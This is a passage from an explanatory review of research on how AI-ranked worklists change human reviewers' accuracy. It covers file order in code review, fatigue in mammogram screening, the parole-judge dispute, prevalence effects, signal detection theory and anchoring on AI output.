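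The same study found that each file added to a pull request lowers the odds of any given file receiving a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a ten-file pull request has about half the odds of one in a two-file pull request. This effect comes from the length of the list, not a file's place in it. Files that later needed a bug fix were slightly more likely to have received comments, so a comment doesn't guarantee that the reviewer caught the bug.

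The paper also misquotes the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, reporting that bugs in the first file were "64% more likely to be detected". The original figure is a 64% reduction in the odds of detection when the file came last, and it applies only to the corner-case bug.

### File names and reviewers' own routes

Alphabetical position can be misleading because it is related to what a file contains. Test files, which check that the rest of the code works, tend to come late in the alphabet, and in the model by Fregnan and colleagues they had about half the odds of receiving a comment. The model accounts for this, but it may not account for other patterns in file names. For example, Rahman and colleagues suggest that files early in the alphabet may more often hold core components, which change often and tend to have more bugs. The experiment with swapped files avoids this problem because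 the same code appeared in both positions.

Many reviewers also depart from the listed order. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 42.4% said they follow it, while others start with the most important code or read related files together. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, a study of 23,241 pull requests, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same behavior. In 44.6% of the pull requests, the reviewer went back at least once to comment on a file higher in the list.

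Reviews with comments on more files followed alphabetical order more closely overall. Among reviews that departed from that order, 77% of those with comments on three files began somewhere other than the first file, compared with 49% of those with comments on ten. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that reviewers fall back on the listed order when a review is large. If so, the list influences reviewers most in large reviews, where they have the most to overlook. However, the data show only the order in which reviewers wrote comments, and a reviewer might read every file before commenting on any.

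The experiment compared files listed first with files listed last, regardless of the order in which participants read them. Reviewers who leave the listed order probably make its effect look smaller, so the effect of reading a file last could be larger than 25 points. But a ranker controls only the list, so the effect of listed position is more useful for judging a ranker.

Departing from alphabetical order might also improve a review. Reviewers who did so commented on 42.1% of the files on average, compared with 39.0% for those who kept to it. But more careful reviewers may be more likely both to choose their own order and to comment on more files, so this doesn't show that the order caused the difference.

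### Reading the tests first

If reviewers find more in whatever comes first, putting the most important files at the top seems likely to improve the review. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) tested what happens to the files that come later. Some programmers recommend reading the test files before the production code, which does the program's actual work, because tests show what the program is supposed to do.

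In the experiment, 92 developers completed more than 150 reviews of two changes to an open-source project. The researchers made sure the changes contained both bugs and maintainability problems, such as misleading names, which make a program harder to work on without breaking it. They randomly assigned each participant to see either the tests or the production code first.

| Average share found | Tests first | Production code first |
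|---|---|---|
| Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% |
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% |
| Maintainability problems in tests | 18% | 13% |
| Maintainability problems in production code | 8% | 21% |

Compared with participants who saw the production code first, those who saw the tests first found more than twice the share of bugs in the tests, but well under half the share of maintainability problems in the production code. The other two differences could be due to chance, as could the difference in average review time (7 minutes 11 seconds with tests first and 6 minutes 27 seconds with production code first). The experiment shows that changing the order moved attention from one part of the code to another, but Spadini and colleagues do not report a total across the categories, so it doesn't show whether either order was better overall.

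Order alone may not explain the size of the shift. Participants had to click a button to see the second part of the code, and some may have spent little time on it or never opened it. Continuing to the next file is easier in an ordinary pull request. A third group saw only the production code and found 28% of its bugs and 18% of its maintainability problems, much like the group that saw it first. Having tests to read afterward therefore seems to have drawn little attention away from the production code, while reading them first drew away more.

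AI ranking involves a similar trade-off. Moving a file up helps only if the extra problems that reviewers find at the top matter more than those they miss further down.

### AI tools that reorder or group changes

*An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction* (Olewicki, Habchi and Adams, 2024) comes closest to testing a ranked list of files. In an initial study, 29 experts wrote 23% more comments with a reordered list than with an alphanumeric one. Reordering also raised the share of hot spots (files that needed a comment or a revision) that they identified to 28%, and the share of their choices that were correct to 53%. These results encouraged the researchers to develop AI models that predict where reviewers should look. But more comments don't necessarily mean more bugs found, and participants still missed most of the hot spots.

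*CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) groups changed functions by which ones call each other, even if they are in different files. It analyzes the code without an AI model, but its developers expect it to help people review code written by AI. They examined 15 pull requests in detail and found that 58 of the 110 called functions a reviewer needed to read were in a different file from the code that called them. An alphabetical list can put the two files far apart.

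Seven developers then reviewed one pull request with CG-Diff and another on GitHub. CG-Diff helped them get an overview of the code and move around it, although some found it confusing that the same function could appear in several groups. The tool also added links and a new layout, so the study can't isolate the effect of the order. The study also didn't measure how many bugs the developers found, and Gyawali and colleagues told them that the number of problems they identified was not the point.

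*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study with JetBrains, asked developers what they would need in order to review AI-written changes across several files. It explored features and ways of working but did not compare different orders of the same files.

None of this recent work isolates the effect of order. That would take an experiment much like the one from 2022, in which everyone reviews the same files, with known bugs, in the same display, but half the reviewers see the files ranked by an AI instead of alphabetically. The result might differ from the 25 points that Fregnan and colleagues measured for the corner-case bug. Reviewers know that the last file in an alphabetical list is as likely to matter as any other. If they knew an AI had put a file last because it looked harmless, they might read it even less carefully.

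## Fatigue: does accuracy fall as a reading session goes on?

The code reviews in these experiments took only minutes, but radiologists and content moderators may work down a list for hours, long enough for tiredness to affect what they notice.

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45, as Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They also did worse after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting targets during a monotonous task the vigilance decrement. It has shaped working rules, such as a European regulation that gives airport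 baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

A vigilance decrement would make the order of a worklist matter. Suppose a radiologist catches 90% of cancers at the start of a session and 80% at the end, with a steady decline in between. Under FIFO, cancers are equally likely to turn up anywhere in the session, so the radiologist catches 85% of them on average. If a ranker moves five of every six cancers into the first tenth of the list, the average rises to almost 89%. But the radiologist has only an 80% chance of catching a cancer that the ranker puts last.

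Most of the evidence that performance declines with time on a task comes from laboratories, where a miss harms nobody. Of the 608 studies that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted, only four involved people doing their real jobs.

### Reversing the second reader's order

In England, two readers examine every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), usually in batches of about 35 women and in the same order. If vigilance falls during a batch, both readers are least alert for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested reversing the order for one reader. For each batch, software chose at random whether the two readers would work in the same or opposite orders. With opposite orders, one reader would be fresh when the other was tired, and should catch some cancers the tired reader missed. The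 two would disagree more often, a third reader or a group would settle the disagreements, and the program would find more cancers.

The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centers.

| Share of women | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

Chance could explain all three differences. The researchers designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so the trial narrowly rules out a gain that large. At most centers the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centers where the second reader could not.

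Because comparing pairs of readers tests fatigue only indirectly, the researchers also ran an unplanned analysis that followed the first reader's decisions through each batch. The odds of finding a cancer were almost the same for the fortieth woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). But the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, or 18 fewer per 1,000. Since readers still found about as many cancers, nearly all of those 18 women would have been healthy.

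The ASCO Post's *Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Mammograms* reports these rates as 6.4 and 4.6 women per thousand, but the correct figures are 64 and 46. The reported rates are impossible because the program found 8.8 cancers per thousand, and it can't have found cancer in more women than it recalled. The correct rates are higher than the overall recall rate of about 4% because the third reader or group overrules some of the first reader's recalls.

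### Sessions of up to 200 mammograms

In laboratory studies the decrement usually takes 25 to 35 minutes to develop fully, but a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read, so the trial's batches might have been too short to show it. Many readers went straight from one batch to the next, however, so in 2024 Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same data to study sessions of up to 200 women without a 20-minute break. Sessions that long took most readers more than two hours. They also counted cancers found through symptoms within three years of screening, some of which the readers had missed.

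The share of cancers detected did not fall significantly as the session went on. Readers became faster, from an average of 74 seconds per woman at the start to 55 at the two hundredth. After adjustment for the women's age and screening history, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. A break of 20 minutes or more partly reversed this fall.

The reversed batches from the original trial helped to show that this fall was an order effect. The two readers saw the same women in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer as they went on, so differences between the women can't explain the fall.

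The evidence that detection holds up is less conclusive. For every five additional women, the odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 190 women, the odds would fall by about 7%, with an interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so a modest decline over a long session is still possible.

### Why Norwegian readers found fewer cancers later on

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, did find a decline. They analyzed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's screening program and treated a pause of at least 15 minutes as the end of a batch. In the table, "cancers present" means the cancers a reader caught plus those that only the other reader caught.

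| Position in batch | Cancers present, per 1,000 | Cancers caught, per 1,000 | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 93.2% | 6.5% |
| 4–16 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 88.8% | 4.9% |
| 17–33 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87.8% | 4.4% |
| 34–66 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 86.2% | 4.1% |
| 67 and later | 4.5 | 3.8 | 83.7% | 3.5% |

Radiologists found almost twice as many cancers at the start of a batch as at the end, mainly because more of the women at the start had cancer. If the radiologists had kept their initial sensitivity of 93.2%, they would still have found only 4.2 cancers per 1,000 in the last group. Of the total fall of 3.4 per 1,000, about 3.0 therefore comes from fewer women having cancer and 0.4 from lower sensitivity.

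The mix differed because staff had apparently been sorting the list themselves. Backmann and colleagues believe that radiographers or the first reader sometimes told the next reader about a suspicious mammogram, and that reader then opened it early. Radiologists caught 47.7 cancers per 1,000 among the 5,577 mammograms they read singly rather than in a batch.

To reduce this problem, the researchers left the first three positions out of their statistical model and adjusted for the time of day, the day of the week and the individual radiologist. Modeled sensitivity then fell only from 88.6% at position 10 (88.7% in the paper's discussion) to 87.7% at position 60. It fell further in very long batches, to 82.4% at position 300.

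Even this smaller decline may not be fatigue. If staff also pulled forward some cases that landed after position 3, the cancers left for later would tend to be the faint ones. The study also counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader caught it, so the results exclude cancers that both readers overlooked.

The English and Norwegian results are more alike than they first appear. In both countries, readers sped up and raised fewer false alarms as they went on, which suggests that they began to require more evidence before calling a mammogram suspicious. Readers who start out recalling women with barely any sign of disease will miss few additional cancers by becoming stricter, but readers who are already strict will miss more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in the two programs differ in how strict they are at the start, although the programs also differ in how often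 they screen and in the women's risk of cancer.

The researchers nevertheless give different advice. Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70, while Taylor-Phillips and colleagues would let readers continue to 200 if they wish. In the Norwegian model, a reader at position 300 raises 21 fewer false alarms and catches 0.6 fewer cancers per 1,000 women than at position 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many avoided false alarms would justify missing one cancer.

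### Separating tiredness from expectation

Expectation, as well as tiredness, might lead a reader to report less as a session goes on. A radiologist who has just cleared fifty normal scans may expect the next one to be normal too, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) looked for both effects in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, using six earlier experiments, two of which they combined. In the sets used, 41% to 76% of the cases were abnormal, far more than in screening.

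The table shows the change over a session in percentage points. Specificity is the share of normal cases that readers correctly clear. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance.

| Cases in a session | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15 | +8 |
| 50 mammograms | −7* | +7* |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1* | +27 |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 | +5* |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 | +3* |

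The three longest sessions are consistent with a decline, but they don't show what caused it, because tiredness and expectation would both be expected to lower sensitivity or raise specificity over time, with a larger change where abnormal cases are rare.

The drop of 41 points on chest CT scans looks more like tiredness. Half of those scans contained a nodule, so readers had little reason to expect fewer as they went on. The images also scrolled at a fixed speed, so readers couldn't slow down when their attention slipped. In screening, a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. But most of these experiments used only a few case orders, so harder cases could also have fallen late in the session by chance.

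### The parole judges

When cases aren't reviewed in random order, a reviewer can appear fatigued without being so. The best-known dispute over this concerns Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to 65% after a food break.

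Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, who increasingly chose the easier option of leaving things as they were. That explanation holds only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. They argued that it was unrelated, because a prisoner's place depended on when the attorney arrived.

Two critics, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without an attorney, who were less likely to get parole, usually went last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they accounted for this. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as steep.

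Glöckner then showed that a similar decline could appear even if cases came up in random order. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2. With five minutes left before a break, 12% of the favorable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones. Since 36% of all rulings were favorable, a judge who avoids starting cases that won't fit would rule for the prisoner in only about 13% of the cases started at that point. In Glöckner's simulation, a judge who planned this way and made no errors produced a decline about as large as the real one.

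This assumes that the judge or a clerk can roughly guess how long the next case will take, which Danziger and colleagues say the judges could not do. Without that foresight, the simulated drop was only about 15%, and it came from how the original study trimmed its data.

In *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) assumed the order of cases was random and tested the psychological explanation instead. If granting parole uses up more mental energy than refusing it, a judge who has granted several requests should be less likely to grant the next. They found strong evidence against this when they treated all the judges alike, and mixed results when they allowed for differences between judges. They concluded that the theory had little support, though a more general kind of fatigue could still play a part.

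An AI ranker creates the same difficulty by design, because it puts the most likely positives first. An auditor who plotted the share of positive decisions by position would see a curve much like the judges', even if the reviewer never tired. To separate fatigue from sorting, the auditor needs items whose position doesn't depend on their content, as in the reversed batches of the English trial.

### What a ranker could gain by timing

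The Norwegian model gives a rough estimate of how much a ranker could help by showing readers the likely cancers while they are fresh. Moving a cancer from position 60 to position 10 raises the chance that a reader catches it by 0.9 percentage points. With about 4.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, that gain on every cancer would add one detection in roughly 25,000 readings. Moving cancers up from position 300 would add about one in 3,600. The second reader would have caught many of these cancers anyway, and the English data suggest a smaller gain or none.

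Readers also recall more healthy women at the start of a session, so a ranker that wrongly moves a healthy woman to the front may make her more likely to be recalled unnecessarily.

The order of cases can help readers for reasons unrelated to fatigue. In *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2024), 13 radiologists read the same 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, in several orders. The idea was that the eye adapts to a run of similar images. When the examinations ran from low to high breast density, readers took 24.3 seconds per case, compared with 27.9 in random order. They caught 81% of the cancers either way, and their overall accuracy, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.92 to 0.93. Having an AI group examinations that looked alike did not improve accuracy and made reading slightly slower.

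Most of the evidence against a large fatigue effect comes from specialists who set their own pace, choose their own breaks and share every case with a second reader. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues expect their results to apply best to other self-paced work in radiology and pathology. They also describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose detection stayed fairly steady at low and medium workloads but declined over time at high ones.

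That is a reason for caution about moderators who must meet hourly targets and radiologists who work alone through busy nights. Programmers who check AI-written code all day may also tire in ways that a short experiment can't detect. None of these studies tested such work, so the benefit of putting important items early in those shifts is unknown.

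## Judgment: how neighbouring cases and rank change the standard applied

Even a rested reviewer may judge the same item differently depending on the items around it. A ranker changes the surrounding items by leaving very few positives in the tail (the low-ranked part of the list), as in the earlier chest X-ray example.

Software that detects bleeding on head scans can make bleeds much more common at the front of a worklist than in the rest of it. When Agarwal and colleagues pooled results for such products, the software caught 90% of bleeds and correctly cleared 90% of scans without one. They took 10% as a realistic share of scans with a bleed. At that rate, out of 1,000 scans, the software would move 90 of the 100 with a bleed to the front, along with 90 of the 900 without one. Half of the 180 scans at the front would show a bleed, compared with 10 of the remaining 820, or 1.2%.

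### How much evidence is enough

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates two things that affect a reviewer's accuracy. The first, written d′, is how well the reviewer can tell positives from negatives. The second, the decision criterion, is how much evidence the reviewer requires before calling an item positive.

Suppose each item gives the reviewer an impression of a certain strength. Negatives average 0 and positives average 2, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Some positives then look weaker than some negatives, so every criterion leads to some mistakes. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion depends only on the prevalence, p:

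criterion = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

At a prevalence of 50%, the best criterion is 1, halfway between the two averages. The reviewer catches 84% of positives and raises false alarms on 16% of negatives. At 5%, the best criterion rises to 2.47, and the reviewer catches only 32% of positives but raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of negatives.

The stricter criterion minimizes total mistakes, even though it misses two thirds of the positives, which looks like carelessness. Among 1,000 items with 50 positives, it produces about 40 mistakes (34 misses and 6 false alarms). Keeping the criterion at 1 would produce 159, of which 151 are false alarms.

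Doctors consider a missed bleed much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the best criterion for a list with 10% bleeds is 1. The table applies this weighting to the 1,000 head scans and assumes that the radiologist adjusts perfectly to each part of the ranked list.

| | FIFO | Front of ranked list | Tail of ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 180 | 820 |
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 90 | 10 |
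| Best criterion | 1.0 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| Bleeds caught | 84% | 98% | 46% |
| False alarms among other scans | 16% | 54% | 2% |

With the ranked list, the radiologist catches 93 bleeds instead of 84 and raises 63 false alarms instead of 143. This improvement comes from combining the AI's opinion with the radiologist's. But of the ten bleeds that the AI missed, the radiologist now catches about five, compared with about eight under FIFO. Those patients' scans wait longer, and the radiologist then reads them more skeptically. A hospital that counted only total misses would not notice this harm, because the total falls.

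The table also assumes that the AI and the radiologist make unrelated mistakes. If the AI missed those ten bleeds because they were faint, they would probably look faint to the radiologist too. If their average strength were 1 instead of 2, the radiologist would catch half of them under FIFO but only 14% in the tail.

### What people do when positives are rare

People become stricter when positives are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. These prevalences are almost the same as those at the front and in the tail of the head-scan list.

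*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Most compared a prevalence of about 50% with one of 2% to 5%. Rarity made people's criteria stricter by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect by the standards of psychology, but had no reliable effect on d′. The shift was larger for larger differences in prevalence, and did not differ significantly between professionals and novices.

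The true effect is probably somewhat smaller. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. The researchers also could not get data for more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. Habit may inflate the effect in the laboratory too, where someone who has pressed the "absent" key fifty times in a row can easily press it again by mistake. A radiologist writing a report is less likely to make that mistake.

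#### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

The best evidence from medical practice comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. They added the cases so slowly that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Radiologists had overlooked some of these cancers a year or two earlier. Nine months after this part of the study ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%.

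The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic was caught by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were caught by all six. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference could be due to chance.

Prevalence wasn't the only difference, because the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. A stricter criterion doesn't seem to explain the whole difference in results. In the bell-curve model, tightening the criterion enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would raise misses only from 12% to about 17%. This estimate is rough because there were only 50 mammograms without cancer, but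 it suggests that the radiologists also distinguished cancers from healthy tissue better in the laboratory.

One possible reason is that people give up sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed that a searcher has two thresholds, one for calling something a target and one for stopping the search. A reader who stops before seeing a suspicious spot will miss it, however lenient their standard for what counts as suspicious. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) offers another explanation, that people's minds wander when there is rarely anything to find, which would make the effect partly one of attention.

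The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed a larger share of lesions when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. If so, positives wrongly ranked near the bottom of a worklist would be most likely to be missed when they are also hard to see.

Extreme rarity may matter even more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-security game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These frequencies are for each kind of item, not for illegal items as a whole. The result suggests that reviewers would be especially likely to miss an unusual kind of bleed in the tail of the worklist.

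At the top of the list, reviewers can make the opposite error and flag too many items. *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes the abstract of a study that simulated a baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. The searchers became too willing to report a target and raised more false alarms. If a ranker mistakenly places a problem-free item among many true positives, reviewers could therefore be more likely to flag it than they would be under FIFO.

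#### How quickly the standard changes

Positive cases go from common to rare down a ranked list within a single session, so it matters how quickly reviewers adjust their standard. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, describes an earlier experiment in which prevalence changed gradually over 1,000 trials. People's criteria followed with a delay, as if they were judging from the last two or three dozen cases. At that rate, a radiologist would apply a lenient standard to the first 30 or so scans of the tail and become strict after that, with most of the 820 still to read.

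But Wolfe also found signs that earlier cases can influence judgments for longer. In an online study, 803 participants judged whether photographs of skin lesions showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They worked in blocks of 80 photographs, of which either 20% or 50% showed melanomas, and in some blocks they learned after each answer whether they were right. A block with feedback and 50% melanomas made participants more willing to call a lesion a melanoma in the next block, while one with feedback and 20% melanomas made them less willing. The shifts were modest, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, but they were as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first and showed no clear sign of fading when participants waited hours or days between blocks. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next one.

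A study of newly trained airport screeners supports the same conclusion. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They detected weapons better in that set and continued to do so in the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

A ranked list also puts the cases most likely to be positive first, which could make reviewers less likely to miss positives ranked too low, at least for a while and if they get feedback on their accuracy. But a reviewer who ends the day on low-ranked cases may start the next day by applying a strict standard to the most suspicious ones. The protection also comes with more false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues once tried seven remedies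 for missed rare targets, and only brief bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms.

### When rarity makes people more lenient

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, that share then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, those participants were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who kept seeing 50% blue dots did not change their answers this way.

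The shift was hard to prevent. It still occurred when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked participants to be consistent and offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent. It occurred whether the number of blue dots fell suddenly or gradually. When blue dots became more common, participants became stricter about what they called blue.

Participants also began to see more neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. In another experiment, participants acted as an ethics board and reviewed 240 research proposals. They rejected more of the ambiguous proposals when clearly unethical ones became rare.

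This predicts that people reviewing a ranked worklist will call items positive more readily near the bottom of the list. A moderator who has worked through threats and graphic violence at the top might start removing merely rude posts further down. Reviewers would then be more likely to catch positives that were ranked too low, but also more likely to flag harmless items.

#### Why feedback matters

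These opposite results appear to depend largely on feedback. When Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) gave participants feedback after every answer, rarity made them stricter, as it had in the search experiments. Without feedback, they tended to become more lenient, though less reliably. Wolfe suggests that when positives are rare, most of the mistakes people learn about are false alarms, so they say "yes" less often. People who get no feedback may notice only that they hardly ever say "yes" and conclude that they are being too strict.

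The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift toward strictness was almost one standard deviation larger when people received feedback after each case. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on cancerous blood cells and road hazards in which rarity made people stricter only when they received feedback. Without feedback, people mostly kept the same criterion and did not become more lenient.

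Reviewers rarely learn the right answer right away. *When experience does not promote expertise* points out that security checks wouldn't need a human screener if anyone already knew the right answer. The tail may therefore make reviewers less strict than most laboratory studies suggest. But the lack of instant feedback doesn't rule out an effect, since the radiologists in the Boston study missed more cancers during ordinary clinical work.

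Some rankers produce signals that resemble feedback, such as the CV sorter's warnings about disagreement. If a reviewer labels a low-scoring candidate relevant, the warning may look like a correction. If the reviewer labels the same candidate irrelevant, no warning appears, which may look like confirmation. Both signals are wrong when the AI has misjudged the candidate.

Wolfe describes an experiment in which Han and Dobbins falsely told participants that some of their misses were correct, and the participants became stricter. Warnings based on the AI's score could therefore make reviewers stricter in the tail even if nobody tells them the truth about a case.

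### Comparing an item with the ones before it

Search-engine developers pay people to judge how relevant documents are to a query, and researchers have studied whether the order of the documents affects those judgments. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) describes a 2013 study by Scholer and colleagues, which found that assessors who began with less relevant documents tended to rate later ones higher, apparently because the early documents set a threshold for the rest.

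A ranked list puts the best documents first, so a mediocre document just below them should get a lower rating than it would in random order. A similar document that follows a long run of irrelevant ones may get a higher rating. Roegiest and Cormack's 2016 experiment fits this pattern. Assessors were less likely to call the same document relevant when it appeared among documents that software had selected as probably relevant than when it appeared among randomly chosen ones.

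This third prediction for the tail, like the experiments with dots, points toward leniency. The type of judgment may help explain why the search studies differ. Whether a post is offensive enough to remove is a matter of degree, and moderators can easily compare it with the posts around it, whereas a small bleed is either on the scan or not, and the main difficulty is finding it. Order might therefore make moderators and hiring committees more lenient in the tail and radiologists stricter, but no experiment here compares the two kinds of judgment within the same ranked list.

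Ranking can also make judgments less consistent. In a pilot study, Tadele Damessie and colleagues found that assessors agreed with each other more when documents came in the order of their identification numbers than when the most relevant came first. If the same is true of moderators, switching to a ranked list might increase disagreement among them even if the posts and the people stayed the same.

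### Reading the AI's opinion from the position

All of these effects can occur in a reviewer who doesn't know how the list is sorted, but one who does can also treat a scan's position as a hint. If the list is sorted by suspicion, they can infer that the AI rated scan 700 as probably normal, even if the software never displays a score.

Small hints about what to expect can affect a search. In an experiment by Cox and colleagues that Wolfe describes, every display contained at least one target. Participants made more errors when told there were "up to two" targets than when told there were "one or two," because the first wording allowed for none. However, *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that people may use a stated prevalence differently from one they have experienced. Telling radiologists how the ranker works might therefore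 affect them differently from weeks of working through its lists.

#### When the hint is sound

Using the hint can be good reasoning. In the head-scan example, the AI puts 10% of bleeds and 90% of the other scans in the tail. A scan without a bleed is therefore nine times as likely to be in the tail as a scan with one, so a radiologist who knows nothing else about a tail scan should divide the odds of a bleed by nine. This changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:81, which matches the 10 bleeds among the tail's 820 scans.

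The radiologist can divide the odds by nine again after looking at the scan only if the AI's mistakes are unrelated to what the radiologist sees. Suppose 100 scans show a faint streak that could be blood, and 20 of them really are bleeds. If the AI responds only to bright patches, it will put all 100 in the tail. The low rank then adds nothing to what the radiologist can already see, so the chance of a bleed is still 20%. A radiologist who divides the odds by nine anyway will put the chance below 3%, because they have counted the streak's faintness twice.

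An item's rank is a more useful hint when the AI has information the reviewer lacks, such as a patient's earlier scans. But the reviewer usually can't tell why an item ranks low, so can't tell whether its rank reflects such information.

Rank can also reflect something other than suspicion. Facebook's ranking also takes into account how fast posts are spreading, so a post near the bottom may clearly break a rule but have hardly any readers. A moderator would be wrong to take its low rank as a sign that the post follows the rules, just as a radiologist would be wrong to take a low rank from a bleed detector as reassurance about a tumor.

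#### How false alarms affect trust

Even the fairly accurate bleed detector in the example is wrong about half of the scans it puts at the front. False alarms are much more common for rarer conditions. In the chest X-ray example, only about one in twenty X-rays at the top showed cancer. A radiologist who keeps finding nothing in "urgent" cases may reasonably stop treating the top of the list as urgent, and then read the few real cancers there with less care.

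Distrust of high ranks may do harm if reviewers don't also become more skeptical of low ones. They could learn from experience to trust the AI's low ranks most, because its mistakes are hardest to notice there. A radiologist who examines a highly ranked scan and finds nothing sees the false alarm immediately. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a bleed on a low-ranked scan, the radiologist may never hear about it, and the case will look like one more normal scan that the AI ranked correctly.

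People can also keep trusting an AI's output after trying to check it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI model was usually but not always right, then let them research its answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong. A written answer makes a much more explicit claim than a place in a list, but the result is still a reason to doubt that careful reading will always undo a first impression created by rank.

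#### Anchoring on what comes first

In the shopping experiment in *First Impressions*, 278 participants rated products on a five-point scale. The researchers altered Amazon's real summaries to create a positive and a negative version of each. According to their model's coefficients, a negative AI summary lowered people's attitude to a product by about 1.5 points when they read it before the reviews, but by only 0.6 when they read it after. Positive summaries had much less influence in either position.

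Psychologists call this anchoring, because later information moves people less once they have formed an opinion. Participants often failed to recognize it. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the user reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but the summary influenced their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. User reviews could still change an opinion based on the AI summary, which is some reason to hope that radiologists can overcome a misleading rank by looking at the scan themselves, although a paragraph of criticism is much harder to ignore than a position in a worklist.

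### What radiology studies leave open

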